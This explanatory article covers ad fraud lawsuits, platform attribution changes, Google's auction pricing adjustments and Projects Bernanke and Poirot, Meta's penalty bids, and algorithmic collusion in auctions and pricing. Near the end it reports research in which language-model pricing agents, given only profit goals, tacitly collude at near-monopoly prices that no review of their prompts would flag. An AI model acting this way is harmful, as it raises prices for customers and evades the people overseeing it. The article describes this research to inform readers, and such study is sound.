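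In 2019 Uber sued five ad networks that it said had received $70 million between 2015 and 2017. According to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?*, Uber alleged that total installs did not drop substantially when it suspended the campaign in March 2017, and that installs not credited to any ad rose by almost exactly as much as installs credited to paid ads fell. In one network's reports, a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users produced 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's ads.

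In a separate dispute, the mobile advertising company Phunware sued Uber over about $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber countersued for fraud. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* reports Uber's claim that the scheme cost it $17 million. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says most of the installs Phunware claimed came from "click flooding", the mass reporting of clicks that never happened. If a network reports enough fake clicks, some will precede real installs by chance.

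The lawsuits did not settle how much of the advertising was fraudulent. According to Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release*, the court struck out both Phunware's complaint and its defence in August 2020 as a sanction. Reed Smith says the court did so because Phunware had destroyed evidence. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2020) shows that the case ended that October with a $6 million payment to Uber and all parties denying wrongdoing. Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020) reports that the parent company of Taptica, one of the five networks in the other suit, paid $1.7 million without any court finding against it.

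Uber's evidence is weaker than eBay's because Uber compared installs before and after the cut and did not keep the ads running in some regions for comparison. Uber had also just faced a boycott, and a recovery from it could have hidden some real effect of the ads. But a recovery would not easily explain why uncredited installs rose by nearly the same number as credited installs fell.

### Junk leads as training data

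A false conversion does more harm when the bidder learns from it, because the advertiser pays for it once and the bidder then counts it as a success and looks for more like it. Anura's *Ad fraud detection that eliminates fraudulent traffic* warns that fake traffic ends up in attribution and bidding systems, though Anura sells software to detect such traffic.

Businesses that sell through salespeople are especially vulnerable to this problem because they often count a completed contact form as a conversion. Suppose a roofing company pays $50 for each form from a homeowner and $5 for each form from a website where bots fill them in. A bidder that maximises forms will move its money to the second source. With $1,000 a week, the company would go from 20 forms to 200, and its cost per form would fall by 90%. The results in its ad account would look better, and the company would discover the problem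 only when its sales staff called the numbers on the forms. Marketers often complain of similar problems in automated campaigns, but they rarely publish figures showing how common or costly they are.

The usual remedy is to report a later event to the platform, such as a signed contract, so that the bidder learns from real customers, but this gives it much less data. *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidance from Meta that a group of ads needs about 50 conversions a week to leave its "learning phase", and that groups below that number paid 28% more per purchase. Part of that gap may exist because ads that sell badly have few conversions. If one roofing lead in ten becomes a customer, a campaign with 60 leads a week would pass 50 conversions by reporting leads, but would have only six if it reported contracts.

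### Meta changes the count

Advertisers on Meta record conversions with the Meta Pixel, code on their websites that reports events such as purchases. Meta scheduled a new Pixel setting, which counts additional purchases, to start on 12 November 2026. It is on unless the advertiser turns it off. Rijo (2026), in *Meta Pixel will count more conversions from Nov 12*, reports that notices went out in mid-October, about four weeks before the start date.

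The setting is meant to recover sales that Meta could not previously connect to an ad. The customer's phone or computer matches the ad to the purchase, and Meta says it learns only that a sale took place and which campaign should get the credit. Digital Matters' *Meta Pixel Now Measures Conversions on the Customer's Device by Default* (2026) explains that the setting does not apply to people in the EU or the UK and works only on websites that require customers to log in with an email address or phone number. Meta's attribution windows stay the same.

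Many of these recovered sales may well be genuine, in which case including them improves the count. But even a full count of attributed sales includes people who would have bought anyway, so it does not measure how many sales the ads caused.

Meta has not said whether the recovered sales will influence bidding. If they do, cost caps will loosen without advertisers changing them. For example, a campaign with a $40 cap might spend $4,000 a week and record 100 sales, while another 25 go unrecorded. Once Meta counts all 125, the recorded cost per sale falls to $32. The bidder could then spend up to $5,000 a week within the cap, even if the extra $1,000 brought in no sales. To keep the old limit, the advertiser would have to lower the cap to $32, much as Google's scheduled advertisers had to lower their daily budgets. But the advertiser could work out the new cap only after seeing how far the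 count had risen.

Yiqi Wu, who runs the e-commerce tracking firm Aimerce, complained that the change came just before Black Friday, but he advised against opting out automatically. Rijo reports that Wu told advertisers to compare the purchases in Meta's reports with their shops' actual orders and to watch whether the ratio changed.

Meta has long argued that simple attribution rules give its ads too little credit. In its own paper covering 307 studies and 54 advertisers, Meta put the median shortfall at 31%. That is plausible for some rules, since counting only last clicks misses people who see an ad, don't click and buy later. Attribution can therefore err in either direction, which is a good reason to test it but a weaker reason to let the seller of the ads decide how to correct it.

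Such changes are now frequent. LiftLab, a measurement vendor, counts four updates to Meta's attribution between January and June 2026. According to TheOptimizer, one of them made a video ad count as engagement after five seconds of viewing instead of ten, while other new rules removed some conversions from reports. Jon Loomer's *Meta Introduces a New Automatic Events Feature* adds that Pixels created since 3 August detect events automatically unless the advertiser switches this off. An advertiser who compares this year's cost per conversion with last year's may be comparing different quantities.

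### Incrementality as a setting

Platforms now offer to steer bidding towards incremental sales directly. LiftLab dates Meta's version, called incremental attribution, to April 2025. Advertisers can use it as a column in their reports or as the goal of a campaign. AdExchanger's *Meta hones its AI-based campaign steering for brands that share more data* explains that Meta predicts the number of incremental sales from data on thousands of past campaigns, rather than measuring it by withholding the advertiser's own ads.

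The research on Meta's tests suggests that such predictions can be much better than ordinary attribution. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on randomised tests and used it to predict the results of others. The model explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for unadjusted click-based counts, and its conclusions differed from those of the tests in 8% to 12% of campaigns. Amazon uses a version of this method, and Meta developed a similar one independently. One of the paper's three authors works at Meta and the other two hold posts at Amazon.

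The predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar cases. The share of variation explained fell to 72% for advertisers who were not in the training data, and by 21 percentage points when the model had to predict results from a different year. Each test also included at least a million people. A bidder that optimises for the prediction could make it even less accurate, because the bidder will favour whatever the model overrates, and the relationship between the model's inputs and real sales may then change. Platforms would need to keep running new randomised tests to detect this.

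Google also offers holdout tests. Its *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* says that Google's attribution model "calibrates using incrementality signals" and that campaigns using its conversion-based bidding have higher lift. Both statements may be true, but an advertiser can't easily check them.

Even a randomised test can mislead advertisers if the platform miscounts the results. In November 2020, as Gordon and colleagues note, Facebook disclosed that a bug in its testing system had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures for about a year. eBay's regional experiment did not rely on a platform's figures, because eBay turned its ads off in some places and checked its own sales records. Any advertiser can do the same on a platform that allows targeting by location, although a small one may need a long time to get a clear result.

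## Google's auctions and the seller that runs the bidder

A platform that can redefine a budget or change how it counts conversions usually also controls the rule that turns bids into prices. A change to that rule can cost advertisers money even if their budgets, targets and conversion counts stay the same. Two federal antitrust cases against Google, one about search and one about display ads, made public many internal documents and sworn statements about such changes. Texas and other states made further allegations in a separate lawsuit.

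Google's interests can differ from an advertiser's because the advertiser wants the better deal, while Google earns more fees when the ad is bought on its own exchange. According to an internal presentation, Google's *Programmatic Overview* (2018), the company kept about 30% of an open-auction purchase when the advertiser bought through DV360, its demand-side platform, and the publisher sold through Google Ad Manager. Google charged publishers 20% on such sales, which implies that DV360 had already taken about 12.5%. On a $100 purchase, Google would therefore earn about $30 if DV360 bought the ad on Google's exchange and about $12.50 if it bought on a rival's.

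### Three ways to raise the price of a click

On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. His opinion describes three adjustments that Google used to raise the price of those ads: squashing, format pricing and randomised ranking. Google employees called them "pricing knobs".

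All three alter the same basic auction. Roughly, Google multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a click and ranks the ads by the result. Suppose plumber A bids $5 a click and has a predicted click rate of 10%, while plumber B bids $4 and has a rate of 5%. A's score is 50 cents per showing and B's is 20 cents. A gets the top position and pays $2 a click, which is just enough to match B's score (20 cents divided by 10%).

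Squashing narrows the gap between predicted click rates. If Google treats B's rate as 5.5%, B's score rises to 22 cents and A has to pay $2.20. The ads appear in the same order and the same people click on them, but A pays 10% more. Economists often write the squashed score as

bid × (click rate)^α,

where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. A then pays $4 × (5/10)^α per click. That is $2 when α is 1, about $2.30 when α is 0.8, and $4 when α is 0 and click rates no longer count at all. Some squashing can be reasonable, because predicted click rates are uncertain and a ranking that trusts them completely gives established ads a big advantage. But whoever sets α also sets A's price.

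Format pricing charges more for larger ads, such as those with extra links or a phone number. Suppose extra links raise A's click rate from 10% to 12%. If A still paid 20 cents per showing, it would get the additional clicks free, and its average price per click would fall to $1.67. If Google charges $3 for each additional click, A pays $26 for every hundred showings and gets 12 clicks, at an average of $2.17. A may be happy with this, since it was willing to pay $5 a click. Google argued that better formats are worth more to advertisers, which is often true. But in this example, Google chooses the $3 price, and no competitor's bid determines it.

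Randomised ranking sometimes swaps two ads whose scores are close. Suppose Google swaps two ads in a fifth of auctions whenever the higher score is less than 10% above the lower one. If B improves its ad until it scores 47 cents against A's 50, A loses the top position in those auctions. A can prevent this by raising its bid from $5 to about $5.18, an increase that would gain it nothing in the ordinary auction. B also has a reason to bid more, because a closer score gives it a chance of coming first. Prices rise with the bids, since each advertiser's price depends on the bid below it. Swapping also has benign uses, such as letting Google measure how the second ad performs at the top.

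### Why few advertisers noticed

Mehta found that Google could profitably raise text-ad prices by 5% to 15% because too few advertisers would leave. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising products, had testified that changes to the auctions raised prices by about 5% for the typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches. He also said that Google tended not to tell advertisers about such changes.

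Google argued that prices had risen because the ads had improved. It said better predictions matched ads to searches more closely, so a click was more likely to lead to a sale and was therefore worth more. Mehta did not accept that this explained the whole increase. A courtroom slide from the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes his conclusion that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level".

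The slide also quotes his finding that text ads had become worse for advertisers in two ways. Google gave them less information about which searches had triggered their ads, and it no longer let them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad on searches that resemble the advertiser's chosen keyword. Matching can find customers the advertiser would have missed, but it also puts more bidders into each auction, which tends to raise prices. Less detailed reports make it harder for advertisers to tell which effect is larger.

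According to the opinion, Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake each increase for the ordinary "noise" of the auction. Small increases are hard to detect. Suppose an advertiser's average price per click varies randomly from week to week, with a standard deviation of 10%. To be reasonably sure of detecting a permanent 5% increase, the advertiser would need about 63 weeks of data before the change and another 63 after it. It would also need to know when the change happened, and even then it could not tell whether a new pricing rule or a new competitor had caused it.

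An automated bidder with a cost target makes the increase still harder to see. Suppose the plumber pays $2 a click and one click in twenty leads to a job, so each job costs $40, which is exactly the target. If every click becomes 10% more expensive, the same purchases would cost $44 per job. The bidder drops its most expensive purchases until the average is back at $40. The plumber's report still shows the target being met, and the only sign of the price rise is fewer jobs, which the plumber could easily blame on a slow month.

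### Project Bernanke

The search case concerned the auction itself, while the display ad cases also covered changes to the bids Google submitted on behalf of its customers.

Google began Project Bernanke in 2013. At the time, small and medium-sized advertisers bought display ads through the tool now called Google Ads, which bid for them on Google's exchange, AdX. AdX ran second-price auctions, and Google Ads could enter the two highest bids from its own customers. Under Bernanke, it sometimes withheld or lowered the second bid, which reduced the price paid to the publisher. It pooled the savings and used them to raise other customers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost.

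The table shows how this could work for two ad slots on different websites, leaving out Google's ordinary fees. A, B and C are all customers of Google Ads.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bids from Google Ads customers | A bids $10, B bids $8 | C bids $6 |
| Highest outside bid | $5 | $9 |
| Ordinary second-price auction | A wins and pays $8 | Outside buyer wins and pays $6 |
| What Google changes | Withholds B's bid | Raises C's bid above $9 |
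| What the publisher receives | $5 | $9 |
| What the Google Ads customer pays | A pays $8 | C pays $6 |
| Change in the pool | +$3 | −$3 |

The publishers receive $14 in total in both versions, but the pool moves $3 from the first publisher to the second. Google keeps nothing from the pool, but its customers now spend $14 through its tool instead of $8, so a percentage commission on their spending brings in 75% more. The outside buyer was willing to pay $9 for the second slot and lost it to someone willing to pay $6.

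Google defends Bernanke by saying that it produced more matches between advertisers and publishers while leaving Google's average margin unchanged. The example partly supports this, since A pays no more than before, C gets a slot it would otherwise have lost, and publishers as a group receive the same amount. Google also said that Bernanke used the kind of bidding data that other buying tools keep, and that there was nothing improper about it.

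Texas alleges that Google deceived both sides and used the scheme to take business from competing buying tools. It says a later version, Global Bernanke, took income from some publishers to subsidise purchases from others. Texas also cites an internal document that put the project's 2013 revenue at $230 million. The project became widely known in 2021, after Google accidentally filed an unredacted document in the Texas case.

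An advertiser who knew about the pool might have bid differently. In an ordinary second-price auction, C could safely bid the full $6 the slot is worth to it. In the example, C pays the full $6, so it gains nothing by winning. It might have done better to bid $4 and let the pool make up a larger difference. Google could reasonably reply that the pool is limited and would probably have been spent on someone else. Either way, C could not work out its best bid from the published rules.

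### Project Poirot

Project Poirot started in 2017 and applied to DV360, Google's tool for larger advertisers. By then, some exchanges that described their auctions as second-price were charging winners more than the second-highest bid. Poirot tested for this and lowered DV360's bids on exchanges where a lower bid seemed likely to leave the advertiser better off.

Google says this saved its customers money, and the arithmetic of first-price auctions supports the claim. Suppose a slot is worth $10 to the advertiser, and the highest competing bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If the advertiser bids $10, it always wins but pays $10 and gains nothing. If it bids $5, it wins half the time and gains $5 when it does, for an average gain of $2.50, the most any bid can achieve. An honest agent that discovered it was bidding in a first-price auction would therefore cut its bids.

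The same cut reduces the exchange's average income from this buyer from $10 per slot to $2.50, a drop of 75%. In a true second-price auction the buyer would still bid $10, so if the same slot is on sale in two places, the second-price exchange is much more likely to make the sale. In 2017 Google's own exchange was the obvious beneficiary. The Justice Department and Texas both alleged that Poirot served to move spending away from rival exchanges when publishers were using those exchanges to escape Google's control.

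Both accounts can be true, since lower bids could help the advertiser and AdX at the same time. A fair test would check whether DV360 applied the same formula to every exchange, including Google's, and whether advertisers kept the savings. A bidder acting only for the advertiser would also have shaded its bids on AdX whenever that benefited the advertiser, for instance after AdX itself switched to first-price auctions in 2019. Only Google has the complete bid records needed to check this.

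Google does not dispute that it ran these projects, but their purpose and effects are contested. Judge Leonie Brinkema's April 2025 ruling against Google in the federal ad technology case did not settle whether either project harmed advertisers. She found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in those markets together. She dismissed the claim about advertiser ad networks, the part of the case closest to Google Ads. Her findings about Google's conduct mostly concern rules that favoured its exchange, AdX, such as "Last Look", which gave AdX access to the best competing bid before it made its own.

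### When it is unsafe to tell the platform your limit

Economic theory explains how a platform could use an advertiser's stated limit against it. Bidding the true value in a second-price auction is safe only while the rules stay fixed. If the platform can raise its minimum price after seeing the bid, an advertiser that bids its true value may pay more. Economists say that such a seller lacks commitment. With automated bidding, the advertiser reports a target average cost and a budget instead, but the risk is similar.

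Suppose a florist tells a platform's bidder to get as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $40. There are ten auctions, and winning any of them produces one sale. The highest competing bid is $10 in five of them and $60 in the other five. The bidder can win all ten for $350, an average of $35 per sale. That leaves $5 of slack per sale, or $50 in total, below the florist's limit.

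The platform can see the slack. It raises the reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell, in the five cheap auctions.

| Reserve price in the cheap auctions | Sales | Florist pays | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | $350 | $35 |
| $20 | 10 | $400 | $40 |
| $28 | 8 | $320 | $40 |
| $40 | 5 | $200 | $40 |

At a reserve of $20, the bidder still buys everything and the average rises to exactly $40. The platform has taken the whole $50 without breaking any instruction. A higher reserve would earn the platform less from the florist, because the bidder uses savings from the cheap auctions to pay for the expensive ones. When the cheap ones cost more, it has to give up some of the expensive ones.

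If the florist had reported a target of $35, the platform could not have raised the reserve at all without losing sales to this customer. The florist would have had the same ten sales for $350, so telling the truth cost it $50. But a target of $30 would have been too low, because the bidder could then have afforded only eight sales. To pick the best false target, the florist would need to know the competing bids in every auction, and it hired the platform's bidder because it doesn't know them.

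*Auctions without Commitment in the Auto-bidding World* (2023), by the Google researchers Aranyak Mehta and Andrés Perlroth, reaches a more favourable conclusion about targets. In the paper, a profit-seeking advertiser can give its bidder either a target for average cost or a limit on what it will pay for each additional conversion. The paper finds that if the advertiser expects the platform to change the rules afterwards, it earns more with the average target.

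The result makes sense if the advertiser plans for the slack to disappear. Suppose the florist earns $80 on each bouquet before advertising costs. If it states $80 as its maximum for any sale, a platform free to adjust its reserves could push prices towards $80. If it instead sets an average target of $40, it commits to paying no more than that on average, so it still keeps $40 per sale even if the platform takes everything the target allows. This protects only an advertiser that sets its target well below its break-even point. If the florist honestly reports $80 as its target, it loses all its profit.

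Fixed rules help, but even if the platform never changes anything, an advertiser can sometimes gain by misreporting its target or budget. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth proved this in 2023 for both first-price and second-price auctions. Bidders with return targets also affect each other's costs, as in the rings of three bidders that never settled. In a 2022 study of return targets in second-price auctions, Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang found that an advertiser's results can be unstable and do not always move in the expected direction when it changes its target. They concluded that second-price auctions lose much of their usual advantage in such markets.

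An advertiser can also learn from experience how its settings affect its results. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Liang and others that presents learning algorithms for an advertiser who can see neither the auction rules nor the bidding algorithm. Such an algorithm might lead the florist to $35 by trial and error, but it would need many rounds, and the platform could change its rules again in the meantime.

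Texas alleges that Google, through a programme called Reserve Price Optimization, used buyers' past bids to set individual minimum prices for them on AdX, while still leading them to believe that they could safely bid their true value. This is the closest real example of a seller raising reserve prices in response to advertisers' cost targets, which the courts did not find that Google had done. Reserve prices are a normal way for sellers to earn more, and publishers received most of the extra money. Texas objects that buyers revealed their values without knowing that Google would use them to set the buyers' later minimum prices.

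Reputation gives platforms some reason to hold back. An advertiser who consistently makes no profit will eventually leave, and the florist's business next year may be worth more to the platform than the $50. Platforms have the least reason to hold back where advertisers have few alternatives and cannot see what changed, which is how Judge Mehta described the market for search ads.

### Penalty bids at Meta

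A 2026 lawsuit against Meta concerns prices that depend on the platform's private opinion of the bidder. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* alleges that since 2024 Meta has charged higher rates to advertisers it suspects of running scams. Meta calls these surcharges "penalty bids". The California county's claims are unproven and rely heavily on Reuters reports about internal Meta documents.

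According to the complaint, Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that chance is at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below the threshold can stay in the auction but must pay more to win. The county's main example is Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. In 2024, Meta allegedly determined that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules against deception, and charged the company a premium instead of blocking it.

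Meta says the policy is meant to reduce scam ads. The County of Santa Clara argues that Meta could instead reject ads it already believes are probably fraudulent, and that the surcharge lets it profit from them. The county also cites an alleged internal rule that barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025.

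A penalty of this kind can keep out some scammers and earn Meta more from others. According to the complaint, Meta adds a value for an ad's quality to the advertiser's bid. Suppose a toy shop bids $2 and gets $2 for quality, for a total of $4. A suspected scammer with no quality value bids $5, and Meta subtracts a $2 penalty, which leaves $3. The toy shop wins an auction it would have lost without the penalty. Now suppose another scammer bids $7, which leaves $5 after the penalty. This scammer wins, and if winners pay the lowest bid that would have been enough to win, it pays $6 instead of the $4 it would have paid without the penalty.

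The complaint does not establish how many suspected scammers fall into each group, so it is unclear whether the policy mainly protects users or mainly raises money. Honest advertisers can lose in either case. The county argues that scammers who remain in the auctions raise prices for everyone else and take ad slots from legitimate businesses. And if Meta's estimates are accurate, one in ten advertisers with a 90% chance of fraud is legitimate, and the automated bidders of these honest firms would pay the penalty too.

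### The remedies so far

Judge Mehta's remedies in the search case address the pricing adjustments directly. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its search ad auctions, so that it cannot quietly raise prices by fine-tuning the auctions. Mehta refused to make Google give advertisers more detailed data about searches, restore a strict form of keyword matching, or sell the Chrome browser. He settled disputes over the judgment's wording in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on 5 December. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed soon afterwards.

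A duty to disclose changes is a modest remedy for prices that the court found were too high. It doesn't reverse past increases, and its effect depends largely on which changes count as material. Google raised prices in steps small enough to be mistaken for normal fluctuations, so a rule that covers only large changes would not cover the practice that led to it. An advertiser who knows when a change happened can at least compare the weeks before and after it.

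In the ad technology case, Judge Brinkema decided on 2 September 2026 that Google could keep both its exchange and its publisher ad server. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must connect its products with those of competitors and share data with them. Google also committed to disclose how its auctions work and to stop Google Ads from bidding in discriminatory ways that harm advertisers and publishers. The department called this relief substantial, but Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the department did not rule out appealing the refusal to break up the business.

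The two sides filed a proposed final judgment on 2 October, with each side's version of disputed passages in square brackets. It was still unsigned four days later, when Rijo (2026) described it in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. They disagreed about how quickly Google must open its exchange, how soon publishers outside the United States would benefit, and how much authority to give a court-appointed monitor. Google also wanted the judgment to state that the restrictions on Google Ads do not rest on any finding that Google Ads has market power. In the opinion, the judge expects Google to implement the changes within 15 months. The restrictions would last six years, not the 15 years the government had requested.

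The proposed judgment covers Google Ads, which used Bernanke, but excludes DV360, which used Poirot. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) criticises that omission because large advertisers use DV360 to buy many kinds of ads. The exclusion follows from the case's focus on publishers' tools and exchanges, but it lets Google run a bidder for large advertisers while also owning one of the exchanges where it bids.

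Even for Google Ads, the rule against favouring Google's own exchange has an exception. According to Montoya, Google Ads may still send bids to Google's exchange and ad server when advertisers have instructed it to meet a return-on-investment goal. A bidder should be free to buy on Google's exchange when that exchange offers the best deal. But many automated campaigns have a return target, so a monitor would need to examine the bids to tell whether a purchase helped meet the target or was only compatible with it.

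## Collusion between bidding algorithms and through shared agencies

Under Project Bernanke, Google's bidder sometimes withheld one customer's bid while another customer was winning, which lowered what the publisher received. Advertisers' own bidders could also lower the publisher's revenue without the platform's help. Suppose two shoe shops would each pay up to $10 for an ad slot and nobody else would pay more than $2. The publisher gets close to $10 if the shops compete, but only about $3 if both keep their bids near $3.

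The owners might agree to bid low, which is ordinary collusion and usually illegal. Without any agreement, each shop's bidding algorithm might learn by trial and error that low bids are profitable, which economists call tacit collusion. The shops might also hire the same agency, which has little reason to let its software raise one client's price by bidding for another. The seller loses about $7 in each case, but competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement.

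Advertisers are buyers, so when they collude, they bid too low, and publishers and platforms lose revenue. Much of the research is about sellers, whose collusion raises prices for customers. In simulations, bidding algorithms have often settled on low bids. In live ad auctions, economists have linked mergers between agencies to lower prices, but no published study has shown separate learning algorithms colluding.

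### Two learners and one slot

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested whether very simple algorithms would end up bidding low. Two bidders compete for the same slot again and again. The slot is always worth 1 to each of them, and each can bid any of 19 amounts from 0.05 to 0.95. Both use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. For every possible bid b, the algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(b), of the long-run profit from making that bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. After each auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

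new Q(b) = 0.95 × old Q(b) + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest Q).

The algorithm learns at a rate of 0.05 and gives future profit a weight of 0.99. It bids at random in 2.5% of auctions at first, and less often over time. It keeps no record of its rival's bids, so it cannot follow a plan such as bidding low until the rival bids high.

If the bidders met just once, the only equilibrium would be for both to bid 0.95 under either first-price or second-price rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In the second-price auctions, the algorithms learned to bid 0.95, and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. In the first-price auctions, the seller earned an average of only 0.24, about three quarters less.

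The difference comes from what a bidder learns when it tries to outbid its rival. Suppose both bid 0.30 and each wins half the time. The table shows what one bidder earns per auction if it changes its bid.

| New bid | Profit in a first-price auction | Profit in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no change) | 0.35 on average | 0.35 on average |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
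| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In the second-price auction, every higher bid earns the same, so a bidder that has tried a high bid has no reason to lower it. In the first-price auction, the best choice is to raise the bid by one step, to 0.35. The rival then loses every auction and starts trying other bids, until perhaps it also reaches 0.35. Each bidder now wins half the time at a slightly higher price and earns 0.325, less than the 0.35 it earned at 0.30. Its estimate of what it would earn at 0.30 is still high, so it tries going back, and with some luck the other bidder does too. The pair keep moving among low bids and never settle at 0.95.

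Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. Limiting the algorithms' experiments to neighbouring bids changed little, which suggests that the algorithms had not just failed to find the profitable bids among so many bad ones. Second-price bidders that started with low bids climbed back to 0.95 as long as they experimented enough, so their high bids were probably not the result of never having come across low ones. Adding an artificial pull towards lower bids reduced bids in the second-price auction as well, which supports the explanation in the table.

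More competition weakened the effect but did not remove it. With three bidders, low bids were harder to sustain, though they returned when the weight on future profit rose to 0.999. Banchio and Skrzypacz also added an outside bid, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The two learners would have done best by both bidding 0.50, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65 and so gave up much of the gain.

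The experiment differs greatly from a real ad market, where a slot's value changes with each viewer and most bidders have budgets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the low revenue as a result for specific implementations of Q-learning with identical bidders.

### Telling bidders what it took to win

When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it also began telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won each auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their algorithms this information, which the algorithms used to update their estimates for every possible bid, including those they had not made. In 500 simulations, bids in the first-price auction rose to about 0.90, almost the competitive level.

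The feedback works by correcting out-of-date estimates. Suppose both bidders have just moved from 0.30 to 0.35. Without feedback, each still has a high estimate for 0.30 from when the rival also bid 0.30. With feedback, each can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have lost the last auction and earned nothing, so its estimate for 0.30 falls and it no longer has a reason to go back. Each can also calculate that 0.40 would have won outright, which pushes bids up.

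This remedy is attractive because the seller can apply it without knowing anything about the bidders' software. However, it only helps if the software uses the information, and it could backfire with more sophisticated algorithms. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a bidder with a memory could use the same reports to take turns with its rival, so that each wins every other auction at a low price. Taking turns is easier to sustain if each bidder can see whether the other has kept to the arrangement.

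Google's decision to publish the minimum winning bid fits these results, but it is not evidence that real bidders had been colluding, because the information also helps honest bidders estimate their rivals' bids, as they must in any first-price auction.

### From pricing programs to language models

Research on algorithmic collusion grew rapidly after a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing products that each cost 1 to make. Under the experiment's assumptions about customers, competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. Each firm would earn about 0.22 per round under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. According to the summary in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026), the algorithms usually captured about 70% of the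 difference, which puts each firm's profit at about 0.30.

Unlike the bidders in the auction experiment, these algorithms based each price on the previous round's prices. They learned strategies that resemble rewards and punishments. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, then gradually returned to the old level.

Sceptics doubted that any firm would use such software, because it needs long and costly training and competitors could exploit it. Language models avoid both problems, since they are already trained and can handle many situations. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in the same kind of pricing game. Each firm's agent saw all past prices and its own sales. The researchers told it in plain language to maximise long-term profit, and did not mention retaliation or price wars,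 or that the competitor was also a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Pairs of agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the firms' profits close to those of a monopolist.

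Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars taken from another run, and let the agent continue. It then set substantially higher prices than it had without the replacement. Reasoning about avoiding price wars therefore seems to be one cause of the high prices, not just an explanation the model produced afterwards.

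The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and finds similar behaviour in first-price auctions. This is evidence that the auction experiment's result was not specific to Q-learning, although these auctions were also simulated.

The findings show that a review of an agent's instructions can miss the risk of collusion. A compliance officer who searched these prompts for a request to collude would find none, and "focus on long-term profit" looks like sensible business advice. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, an antitrust official at the US Justice Department, in 2026 remarks that Fish and colleagues quote.

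### Collusion or poor learning

Algorithms can bid low without having learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have not experimented enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. The distinction matters because better algorithms should eliminate spurious collusion but could make genuine collusion more effective. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) reviews the dispute over genuine and spurious collusion.

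The bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment fit neither category well. They have no memory, so they cannot deliberately punish a rival. A lack of experimentation does not explain their low bids either, since bids stayed low in a run of 100 million auctions in which the algorithms never stopped experimenting. Each algorithm learns as if its surroundings were fixed, although its rival is reacting to it. The low bids result from that mistake, and the seller still loses three quarters of its revenue.

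Rawat measures "bid suppression", any shortfall in revenue compared with a competitive benchmark, which avoids the question of motive. The paper simulates Q-learning, more advanced learners that use information about each auction, and bidders that pace a budget. With Q-learning and fixed values, the number of bidders affected revenue much more than the auction format, which made almost no difference. This suggests that Banchio and Skrzypacz's result depends on details of their set-up.

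The effect of the auction format also reversed depending on the bidding software. The more advanced learners paid more in second-price auctions, while the budget-pacing bidders paid more in first-price ones. Real ad platforms mostly use budget pacing, so advice based on Q-learning experiments could be wrong for them.

Pacing can also look like collusion. A bidder that multiplies every bid by 0.7 to make its budget last will bid $7 for a slot worth $10, even without any information about its rivals. If several advertisers are short of money at once, all their bids will be low. A seller that mistook this for collusion might switch to second-price auctions, which reduced revenue further in Rawat's simulations.

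Researchers on electricity markets have proposed tests that go beyond high profits. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four simulated power generators to sell electricity in 18 versions of a small market. They picked three versions with prices above the competitive level and asked three questions about each:

- If one generator starts maximising its immediate profit, do the others temporarily cut their prices and then forgive it?
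- Does the behaviour weaken when the algorithms have almost no memory and barely value future profit?
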